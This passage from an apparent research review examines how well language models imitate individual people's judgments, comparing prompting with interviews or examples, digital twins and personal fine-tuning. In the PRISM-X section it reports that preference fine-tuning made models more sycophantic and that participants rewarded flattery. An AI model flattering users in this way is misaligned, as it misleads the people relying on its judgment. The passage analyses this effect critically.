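| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
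| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

In the forced choice, the examples raised the accuracy of four language models and lowered that of the other four, and the average stayed at about 58%. The neural network reached 82.4% using the same decisions, so the twenty examples contained plenty of information about each person, most of which the language models did not use.

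One likely reason is that the models' own priorities still shaped their choices. In a separate experiment, Dickerson and colleagues found that models often weighed dependents differently than people did, and some favored patients with fewer dependents. Fine-tuning changed this. When the researchers trained a single adapter on 30 decisions from each respondent, the accuracy of Qwen-3-14B, an open model, rose from 58.0% to 76.7% on the remaining decisions. The prompt didn't identify the respondent, so the model could only have learned what respondents in general tended to choose. This still worked far better than showing a model 20 of a person's own decisions.

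Fitting a separate model to each person still works better than pooling. A neural network trained on the pooled decisions scored 76.6%, about six points below the personal networks. When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, the gap was almost ten points (66.6% against 76.1%). The two tests used different numbers of decisions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people differ a lot in when they refuse to choose. The simulated evaluators also had the most trouble with neutral judgments.

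When a few numbers describe each option, there is little reason to use a prompted language model to imitate someone, because a small model is more accurate and takes almost no computing power to fit. Newer language models may narrow the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable in the test, gained 5.8 and 7.1 points from the examples, and models have improved a great deal since. But they would have to gain another 18 points in the forced choice to match the small model.

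A language model is more useful when the options are texts, because a decision tree can't read a chatbot reply or a medical history. A language model could also score each option on a few attributes, as in DARPA's triage systems, and a small model could then learn from the person's past decisions how much each attribute counts.

Few-shot examples can also work better if the language model has practised using them. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters to predict people's ratings from examples of their earlier ones, and then tested it on people who were not in the training data. They measured the information in the examples as the reduction in the model's average error,

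information = mean(−log p(rating | case)) − mean(−log p(rating | case, examples)).

The examples improved predictions significantly on all four large data sets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. They were more informative than demographic details such as age and education. Unlike in PersonaJudge and the kidney test, training on other people had taught the model what to look for in the examples.

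### What an auditor can learn from the examples

A prompt with eight past judgments is easy to read, and the person can confirm that the judgments are theirs. But many different rules may fit them. If the evaluator always preferred a reply that was both shorter and more cautious, an auditor can only find out which quality the model's choices depend on by testing it on new pairs in which the shorter reply is less cautious. In longer texts, many more qualities coincide in this way, too many for anyone to test them all.

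Spoken reasons narrow the possible explanations for a judgment. If the evaluator said "this one warns her about the dose", they more likely chose the response for its caution than for its brevity. But people gave these reasons after deciding, and He et al. acknowledge that they may be partly rationalisations. The model can also follow a pattern in the judgments that contradicts the stated reasons.

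Sorensen and colleagues make the rule more visible by having one language model read examples of a person's past ratings and write a short profile of the values behind them. A second, fine-tuned model then predicts new ratings from this profile without seeing the examples. On the large data sets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the examples. An auditor can read the profile, which is all the second model is given about the person, and the person can correct it.

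The profiles also changed the predictions in sensible ways. Asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the model gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% when it stressed the collective good. Another model, shown two profiles and two sets of predictions, correctly matched the profiles to the predictions in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the data set.

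A readable profile can still be wrong about the person, because several sets of values may fit the same ratings and the model that writes the profile may pick one arbitrarily. The profiles may also be less specific to each person than they seem. On the toxicity data, assigning everyone one of two shared profiles preserved 60% of the usable information, and eight shared profiles did roughly as well as giving each person their own.

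The decision tree for the kidney decisions avoids the problem because its questions about age, dependents and drinking are the complete rule. An auditor can follow any prediction from start to finish and, if it is wrong, show the respondent where it went wrong. The neural network was about six points more accurate in the forced choice, but its rule is as hard to read as a language model's.

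## Interviews and surveys in the prompt: simulations of 1,052 people

Few-shot examples require a record of similar decisions, and most people don't have one. A patient may never have made a serious medical choice, but could still talk about their life and views. To test how much a model can learn about someone this way, Park and colleagues had 1,052 American adults talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours each. They then put each transcript into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer survey questions as that person would.

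The study became well known through a 2024 preprint, whose simulations used GPT-4o. For the November 2026 version, the researchers reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, tried other kinds of prompt and measured side effects. As a result, many of the numbers differ from the ones people usually cite. Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

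### Five descriptions of the same person

The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans in depth about their lives. The script began with the person's life story and later covered subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. After each answer, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychological experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

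The researchers wrote five prompts about each participant. One gave only age, sex, race, political party and ideology, and another gave a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves. A third listed the participant's other survey answers, a fourth contained the interview transcript, and the last combined the transcript with the survey answers. The model answered up to four questions at a time and never saw the participant's answers to them. When it predicted a personality trait, the researchers removed every question about that trait from the prompt.

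| In the prompt | Survey answers matched (%) | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *Participant, two weeks later* | 79.5 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| *Same typical answer for everyone* | 59.3 | – | 0.28 |

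On the survey, the demographic prompt was hardly better than giving everyone the sample's most common answer, and the self-written paragraph was no better. An interview or a set of survey answers added about nine points, and both together added twelve. The two sources contained partly different information. Interviews worked better for questions about work, religion and well-being, and survey answers for questions about attitudes.

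The study's often-cited accuracy of 85% comes from the 2024 version and is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. On the same scale, the interview prompt now scores 87% and the combined prompt 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so even a crude method scores high on this scale.

The interview stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the script. For about another four in ten, the model could infer the answer from the interview. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from facts about people's lives, which are useful for a survey but may help less with a decision that depends on priorities.

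### Choices with money at stake

The economic games come closest in the study to real decisions, because participants could earn a bonus of up to $10 depending on what they chose. In the dictator game, for example, each participant had $5 and decided how much to give a stranger. In the public goods game, each had $4 and could put some of it into a pool, which the researchers doubled and split equally among four players.

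Richer descriptions did not make these predictions more accurate. The errors in the table are fractions of the possible range, so an error of 0.2 in the dictator game is one dollar. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an average error of 0.28. The differences between the five prompts were not statistically significant.

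The interviews did help a little in predicting who would be more generous than others. Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices averaged 0.11 when the model was given the interview and 0.04 when it was given demographics. The participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. They were therefore fairly inconsistent, but their earlier choices still predicted their later ones far better than the model's simulations from a two-hour interview predicted their real choices.

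Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of observed behaviour. This is the study's most important result for a model meant to make someone's medical or financial decisions. Such a model would still need to be tested on those decisions, even with 72.8% accuracy on a survey.

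### Learning the questions or learning the person

The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, with an adapter. They split the participants into five groups and tested on each group using an adapter trained on the other four. Each training example contained one person's interview and survey answers, followed by that person's answers to the target questions. At test time, the model received the interview and other survey answers of someone new, having trained on the same target questions with only other people's answers.

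With this training, Qwen matched 75.2% of survey answers, up from 69.0% without it. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that had not seen anyone's answers to the target questions, matched 72.8%. When the researchers trained Qwen the same way but gave it only demographics, it matched 62.2%.

The adapter learned the task, which may include how often people choose each option and what a remark about church or work usually implies for a given question. All information about the person came from the prompt. Training added 6.2 points for a model that had this information. Among the trained models, replacing demographics with the interview and surveys added 13 points.

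In the economic games, the fine-tuned model learned the task without learning how individuals differ. Its average error was 0.24, lower than that of any prompt, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Fine-tuning would therefore seem to capture people's choices better than the interviews did if average error were the only measure.

This kind of training also needs other people's answers to the same question. If such answers exist, conventional methods work well too. The researchers trained decision trees on the participants' other survey answers and demographics, and these matched 72.6% of answers, about the same as the combined prompt. With target answers from only 200 people, the trees matched 69.8%, about the same as the interview prompt. Unlike these methods, prompting works for a question nobody has answered before, as is usual with an unfamiliar decision.

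### Traits that come with the description

A simulation can match most of a person's answers and still distort the person systematically. To look for such distortions, the researchers treated the 1,052 simulations as a survey sample and compared its statistics with those of the real participants. In the table below, "Trained" means Qwen fine-tuned with interviews and surveys.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Trained | Participants |
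|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a question's average answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Distance between answer distributions (steps on the scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
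| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Excess towards the most profitable choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Adding interviews and surveys to the prompt closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulations and the participants. The trained model closed 69.3%. The experimental effects it produced were the right size on average, but it had trained on other participants' results in the same experiments, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

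A spread of 0.70 means that simulated answers varied only 70% as much as real ones, so simulations of people with unusual views end up closer to the middle. Any method that always gives its best guess would produce some of this compression, because the common answer is the most likely to be right when information is missing. The decision trees had a spread of 0.85, about the same as the combined prompt. Best guessing explains less of the inflated correlations between questions, which were 1.45 times as strong as the participants' for the trees, but 1.74 times for the combined prompt and 2.83 times for demographics.

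The demographic prompt also led the model to stereotype people. If the prompt said that someone was conservative, the model gave that person conservative views on too many subjects. To test whether richer prompts avoided this, the researchers compared each simulation's answers with the participant's and with the demographic simulation's. Simulations from the self-written paragraph agreed with the demographic simulation 75% of the time and with the participant only 60% of the time. Simulations from the interview and survey answers agreed with the demographic simulation 69% of the time and with the participant 73% of the time. When these simulations differed from the demographic one, they matched the participant 64% of the time, so most of the differences were improvements.

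The last row of the table shows what the researchers call hyper-rationality, which richer data did not reduce. Most of it comes from the public goods game, where a player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar they contribute. Participants contributed 74% of their money, while both the demographic and the combined simulations contributed 56%.

"Hyper-rational" doesn't describe the simulations' play in the other games well, though. In the trust game, players could send money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Sending everything would have earned the most, because the strangers returned 47% of what they received on average. The combined simulations sent 52%, less than the participants' 68%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player always pays more, 98% of the demographic simulations cooperated, compared with 64% of participants.

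A simpler explanation is that the model has default choices. With no information about a person, it sent half of the money in the trust game, contributed half in the public goods game and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding the interviews and surveys changed its choices in the prisoner's dilemma, where 70% of the combined simulations cooperated, but hardly changed them in the other two games. Anyone who delegates a choice to such a simulation may therefore get the model's judgment instead of their own.

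### High accuracy with a correlation of 0.2

A second large project, mostly at Columbia University, reached a more sceptical conclusion. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, knowledge, economic preferences and other traits, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. They built a digital twin of each participant from most of the answers and tested it on the rest, which came from classic experiments on biases in judgment and a study of purchase decisions. When participants repeated these tasks two weeks later, their answers were 81.7% consistent with their first ones. The twins' average accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency.

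The first test did not compare the twins with simpler simulations. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or how likely to apply for a job. They put each person's earlier answers into GPT-4.1's prompt and compared the resulting twin's responses with the person's.

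| In the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation between twins and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Random answers* | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of almost 75% and a correlation of 0.2 seem hard to reconcile, but they measure different things. Both Columbia studies calculate accuracy as follows:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

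Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all their twins answer 5, the twins are off by 1.2 points on average, so their accuracy is 1 − 1.2/6 = 80%, even though their answers don't distinguish between the five people. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. Someone needs to know this before trusting a twin to represent one person rather than people in general.

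The correlation also misses some errors. If two people answered 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5, the twins rank the two people correctly but get both answers wrong. A correlation of 0.20 is low, but the rise from 0.15 shows that the extra answers contained some information about individuals that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' combined simulations correlated with participants' answers at 0.64, much more strongly than Peng and colleagues found, although Park and colleagues used a type of correlation that usually gives higher values for coarse answer scales. They also used a newer model, but that is probably not the main reason for the difference, because Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

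The distance between the profile and the test seems more important. Park's combined prompt contained other answers from the same survey, while the 19 new studies covered subjects far from the twins' profiles. The weak correlations in Park's economic games fit this explanation too. Peng and colleagues also found that twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous experiment, but the effect disappeared in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment, so good results on well-known tests may not carry over to new situations.

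A Dutch study had similar results. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a panel that has surveyed the same households for years. Models were given people's answers from before 2023 and had to predict the same people's later answers to different questionnaires. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of a person's answers exactly. Background facts such as age and income raised this to 50.7%, and adding a summary of past answers and the most relevant individual answers raised it to 53.1%. The simulations improved much more as a group, with the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers falling by about 42%. As with the simulated evaluators, people with unusual patterns of answers were the hardest to simulate.

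### Shorter profiles and outside checks

Few people would carefully check a 6,500-word transcript before letting a model act on it, but much shorter profiles work nearly as well. When Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues replaced about 128,000 characters of survey answers with a summary a tenth as long and got very similar results.

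*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Narriva, a system that writes profiles people can inspect. Narriva reads someone's past answers about privacy and writes a short description of how that person weighs risks and benefits. It then tests the description on the person's known decisions and revises it until the predictions improve. On one data set about sharing personal data, the profiles correctly predicted up to 87% of decisions. Across five data sets, predictions made with the profiles were 6 to 17 points more accurate than those of a model without personal information.

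These profiles were about as accurate as the original answers and used 80% to 95% fewer tokens. They could also reproduce how a population answered a different survey a few years later. This worked less well for surveys almost a decade apart, so a profile can go out of date.

An auditor can't tell from reading a profile which parts of it the model used. In the stereotyped simulations, an auditor would have read a participant's description of themselves without knowing that the model's answers followed demographics more closely than the person. The comparison with a demographic prompt showed this, and any builder could run it for little money. Outsiders are also limited to the data they can obtain. The Twin-2K-500 answers are public, but Park's team has not released the interviews, which are difficult to anonymise.

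### Whether the description lasts through a conversation

In the simulations described so far, the model answered a few questions in a fresh prompt. An assistant acting for someone may have to follow the same profile throughout a long conversation, and several experiments suggest that the profile's influence fades as the conversation goes on.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were about the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as a travel plan for Lyon. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers tested the model's personality and its knowledge of the role. Over time, the models' personality traits moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a role. This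 happened more in conversations about ordinary tasks, which are the kind an assistant would mostly have.

The conversations were well within the models' length limits, so the description was still part of the input. One explanation that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews is that the original instructions become a smaller share of the text as a conversation grows, and so may have less influence on what the model writes next.

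Some simulated people are inconsistent from the start of a conversation, before its length could have any effect. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned eight groups of simulated people for 50 turns each, with follow-up questions that built on earlier answers, and did the same with 63 real people. When the researchers repeated basic questions, such as year of birth, in a new session, characters from the commercial service Character.ai gave the same answer only 55% of the time.

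The twins from Twin-2K-500 contradicted themselves in about 2% of their answers, less often than the real people did, but they gave a substantive answer to only 38% of the questions, compared with 86% for people. Some of these non-answers may be reasonable, since a twin built from survey answers has no information about where the person went to school, for example, and declining to answer is better than inventing something.

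Training can make a model more consistent, at least by the measure used in training. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to play patients, students and chat partners. They rewarded lines that a second model judged to fit the character's description. Consistency rose by between 21% and 59%, depending on the role, and stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

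Kim and colleagues included this trained model in their test, with much less encouraging results. It rarely contradicted itself within a conversation, but only 20% of its answers were substantive, and many had nothing to do with the question. In new sessions, it gave the same answers to basic questions only 31% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the other groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model, but the trained model was also rewarded for avoiding contradictions, which a model can do without saying anything useful.

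Fine-tuning on real speech may be more promising. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and measured how accurately a classifier could identify which participant a simulated speaker was meant to be. Between the early and late parts of a meeting, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.080 for fine-tuned models and 0.128 for prompted ones. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. However, a model could keep speaking recognisably like a person while its judgments changed, and none of these experiments tested whether a model would still make the same difficult decision after 100 rounds.

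A builder can avoid most of the problem by making each important decision in a new prompt with the full profile, much as Park and colleagues did. When they ran the combined simulations twice, 95% of the survey answers stayed the same, compared with 80% for the participants themselves. But a new prompt also leaves out whatever the person has said since the profile was written. A patient who has changed their mind about surgery during the conversation would want the model to consider that, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that training for consistency may penalise this kind of justified change.

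## Fine-tuning on one person's preferences: the PRISM-X experiment

Prompted simulations often fall back on the model's own defaults, even when the prompt includes a long interview. Fine-tuning can change those defaults. The training data can be a person's past decisions or, more commonly, their ratings of a chatbot's answers, which are easier to collect. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own ratings to one trained on everyone's. The team asked the people who had supplied the ratings, whereas researchers usually test such models on simulated users.

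The ratings came from PRISM, a data set that the researchers had collected in 2023 from 1,500 people. Each participant wrote a message to a chatbot, rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced about 46 ratings per person. Two years later, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

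- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, without further training.
- The pooled model was the same model after fine-tuning on all the PRISM ratings together.
- The personal model had similar training on the same ratings, but also learned a code for each participant.
- The prompted model had no further training, and its system prompt described the participant. Some prompts gave only demographics. Others added the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their 2023 conversations. Some participants got the 8B model and others a larger one with 70 billion parameters.

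Each participant did four rounds, one on any topic they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent the same opening message to all four models, without knowing which was which, and picked the best reply. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

### Training on comparisons

Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one a person preferred relative to the other, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a single correct answer. The pooled model used a common version of preference fine-tuning called direct preference optimisation.

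Let x be a participant's message, y₁ the reply they preferred and y₂ the reply they liked less. The original model gives a reply y the probability π₀(y | x), and the model in training gives it π(y | x). The training program calculates

m = β [log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))],

and adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₂, the logarithms of these two factors differ by log 4, or 1.39. This study uses β = 0.5, so m is 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41. With a larger β, smaller changes in probability reduce the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to the original.

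The personal model calculates this margin twice for every pair. For mᵤ, the model's input includes u, the code of the person who rated the pair. For m₀, it includes u₀, a generic code that is the same for everyone. The loss combines the two:

loss = −[α log σ(mᵤ) + (1 − α) log σ(m₀)].

The constant α sets the weight of the personal part. Kirk and colleagues used 0.5, so training gave equal weight to what a particular person likes and what people like in general. The model can also use the generic code for someone who wasn't in the training data.

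A person's code consists of ten user tokens, which the software places in front of the message. Unlike ordinary tokens, these don't stand for any text, and the training program sets their numbers directly. To save data, it builds them from ten shared blocks:

eᵤ = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀.

Here eᵤ is the person's full set of ten tokens, each V is a block of ten tokens that all users share, and w₁ to w₁₀ are the person's own weights. The model learns only ten numbers about each person. All users share everything else, including an adapter that changes the model itself.

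This profile is very compact, but nobody can read it. A participant could check a written description of their preferences but couldn't tell whether w₃ = 0.4 is right. An auditor would have to change the numbers and see how the model's answers change.

### How much of the gain was personal

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one, and liked the prompted model least. The figures below are differences from the generic model's rating on a 100-point scale.

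| Model | First choice after one reply (%) | Rating after the conversation | Rating, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8 | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5 | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Generic | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7 | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Pooled training accounts for three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings, and individual training added only the remaining 1.46 points. When participants ranked the models, the personal model beat the pooled one in just 51% of pairings, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

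Even 1.46 points may overstate the gap between the two models. In 6.7% of conversations, the participant saw an error message instead of a reply at some point, most often with the pooled model. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically. When the researchers instead dropped the affected conversations, the gap fell to 0.9 points. It fell to 0.7 when they dropped every round with an error and to 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had seen one. With this amount of data, a gap of under about 1.3 points could easily be due to chance.

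The experiment also had no swap control, since none of the four models used another participant's code. The personal model differed from the pooled one in its training objective and extra tokens as well as in its information about the user, so a stranger's code might have produced some of the same improvement.

Participants were poor judges of whether a model had been personalised for them. They rated the pooled model 5.5 points out of 100 higher than the generic one on how likely it was to know their preferences, although neither model had any information about who they were. The personal model scored only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one. In 79% of first choices, participants picked the same reply as their favourite and as the most personalised, so asking users whether a model is personalised to them will mostly show whether they like it.

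Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, so pooled training already serves most individuals well. They also point out that people tend to ask about different things, and a pooled model can learn which style suits which kind of question. The small amount of data per person is another likely reason. Forty-six ratings, many about the same few conversations, may contain little information about what distinguishes one person from another.

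The preferences seemed to last. After two years, 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement still described what they wanted, even though the share using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

The advantage also held on emotional wellbeing, a topic the PRISM conversations had not covered. The personal model beat the generic one by 5.3 points on this topic, compared with 6.0 on the other three, and the pooled model beat it by 3.7, compared with 4.5. Chance could easily explain these drops. The result is encouraging, but participants were still chatting with an assistant and rating its replies, so it doesn't show that preferences learned from chat would carry over to a different activity, such as choosing a treatment.

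### Longer, friendlier and more flattering

The fine-tuned models learned, in part, to write more. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, although all four models had instructions to write around 50 words. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57.

Adjusting for length cut the gains in ratings by about two fifths (see the last column of the table) and halved the gap between the personal and pooled models, to 0.7 points. The researchers argue that the personal model must offer something besides length, because it kept a significant advantage over the generic model on every measure. They are right, but the evidence that this advantage comes from learning one person's preferences is mixed. The personal model still did better than the pooled one on first choices,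 but the two had the same odds of coming first in the final rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations on four traits, each from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking (writing more like a friend than a tool) by 0.63. Answers also became more specific (+0.46) and slightly less opinionated (−0.11). These figures aren't adjusted for length, and longer answers tended to score higher on the first three traits, so the extra text may explain part of the increase.

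Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of these traits, even when length and the other traits were held constant. Each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, each point of relationship-seeking with 1.11 and each point of specificity with 4.88. If the link is causal, the 0.50-point increase in sycophancy alone raised ratings by about 1.1 points (0.50 × 2.25), almost as much as the entire personal part of the gain.

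More specific answers are probably a real improvement. Sycophancy is clearly leakage, and it is particularly harmful in a model meant to judge as someone else would. Suppose a hiring manager trains a model on her ratings of chatbot answers and then has it interview applicants. She may have rated agreeable answers highly because she enjoyed reading them, but she wouldn't want the model to agree with every applicant about their own merits. Because all users share the adapter, people who dislike flattery may also get more of it.

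### Simulated participants as judges

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their description of their values and their statement about how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

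Kirk and colleagues checked how consistent participants were by comparing each person's ranking with the order implied by their ratings in the same round. This is an easier test than asking them again two weeks later. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| | Agreement with the participant's ranking (τ) | Same favourite (%) |
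|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25 |
| Simulation with its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3 |
| Simulation reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1 |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8 |

Always naming the personal model, the most popular of the four, would have been right about a third of the time. The simulations that held their own conversations did no better. Yet across all participants, both versions produced average scores for the four models that correlated almost perfectly with the real ones (0.98 and 0.99). A company could reasonably use such simulations to find out which model people prefer overall, but they predict individual preferences poorly.

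The order of the models in the prompt also had a large effect. Simulations that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one best 7.2% of the time, while real participants showed only a slight preference for the last. The researchers shuffled the order, which stops this from favouring one model overall, but each individual judgment still depends partly on position. GPT-4o was already old by 2026, so simulations using newer models may do better.

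### What the experiment leaves open

PRISM-X is a weak test of prompting. The models were small by current standards, the researchers didn't optimise the prompts, and the prompted answers were the shortest. After adjustment for length, the prompted model was no less likely than the generic one to be ranked first, though its ratings stayed lower. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models, but size alone didn't help here. Participants rated the prompted 70B model about six points lower than the prompted 8B one.

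The more important limit is that the experiment measured how much participants liked an answer and did not test whether a model could decide something as they would. A participant may hold a firm view on abortion but enjoy a balanced discussion of it from a chatbot, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to be balanced. To train a model to decide as the participant would, the training data must contain the participant's decisions.

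### One adapter per person

The most direct method is to train a separate adapter on each person's own records. Tan and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as OPPU. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) points out that the method is hard to scale because every new user needs a separate training run.

In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined adapters of this kind with 4.19 million numbers per user. To see how much of each adapter was personal, they took the directions in which some users' adapters changed the model and checked whether other users' adapters changed it in the same directions. 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of the changes, while random directions accounted for under 1%.

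Much of an adapter therefore seems to repeat what other people's adapters contain. The shared directions can still capture personal differences, because users can differ in how far they move along each one. Sui and colleagues built a system on this idea, with a shared set of adapter components and eight trained numbers per user. It also uses each person's history to choose the components. The system beat OPPU and seven other methods on all 12 measures across six tasks, which included labelling texts and predicting ratings.

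*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which trains small models on individuals' text collections, warns that such narrow training can also damage a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. A personal model might then decide more like its owner but ignore a rule in its prompt.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested personal adapters on actual judgments. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Another four had scored how closely two texts matched in meaning, from −5 to 5. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each annotator on hundreds of that person's answers and explanations. For comparison, they gave the same models a prompt with a written profile of the annotator and 50 of the annotator's answers. The figures are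 the percentages of the models' new judgments that exactly matched the annotator's.

| Task | Model | No personal data | Profile and 50 examples | Personal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Qwen3 4B | 47.2 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | 31.5 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Similarity scores | Qwen3 4B | 29.2 | 41.5 | 45.0 |
| Similarity scores | Llama 3.2 3B | 20.7 | 27.3 | 45.0 |

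The adapters performed best in every comparison, though they were trained on more of the person's data than the prompts contained. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the task, as it did when Park's team fine-tuned a model on other people's survey answers. Much larger prompted models, with 70 and 235 billion parameters, narrowed the gap in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then continued the training with the preference loss described above, but with pairs that compared people instead of ratings. The preferred answer was the target annotator's, and the other was a different annotator's answer to the same question, usually with the same label but a different explanation, which helps isolate what is distinctive about one person. This training made the models' answers easier to recognise as the annotator's, but accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.1 points in one case and rising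 by at most 1.0 in the others. They also warn that it can exaggerate a person's habits so much that the imitation is easier to recognise than the person's own answers.

Separate adapters may not always be necessary. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained a single adapter to predict many annotators' ratings and put each annotator's ID in the prompt. The ID improved predictions much more than a demographic description did. But when Chen and colleagues tried a shared adapter with IDs, it distinguished the annotators much less clearly than separate adapters did. An ID is also useless for anyone not in the training data.

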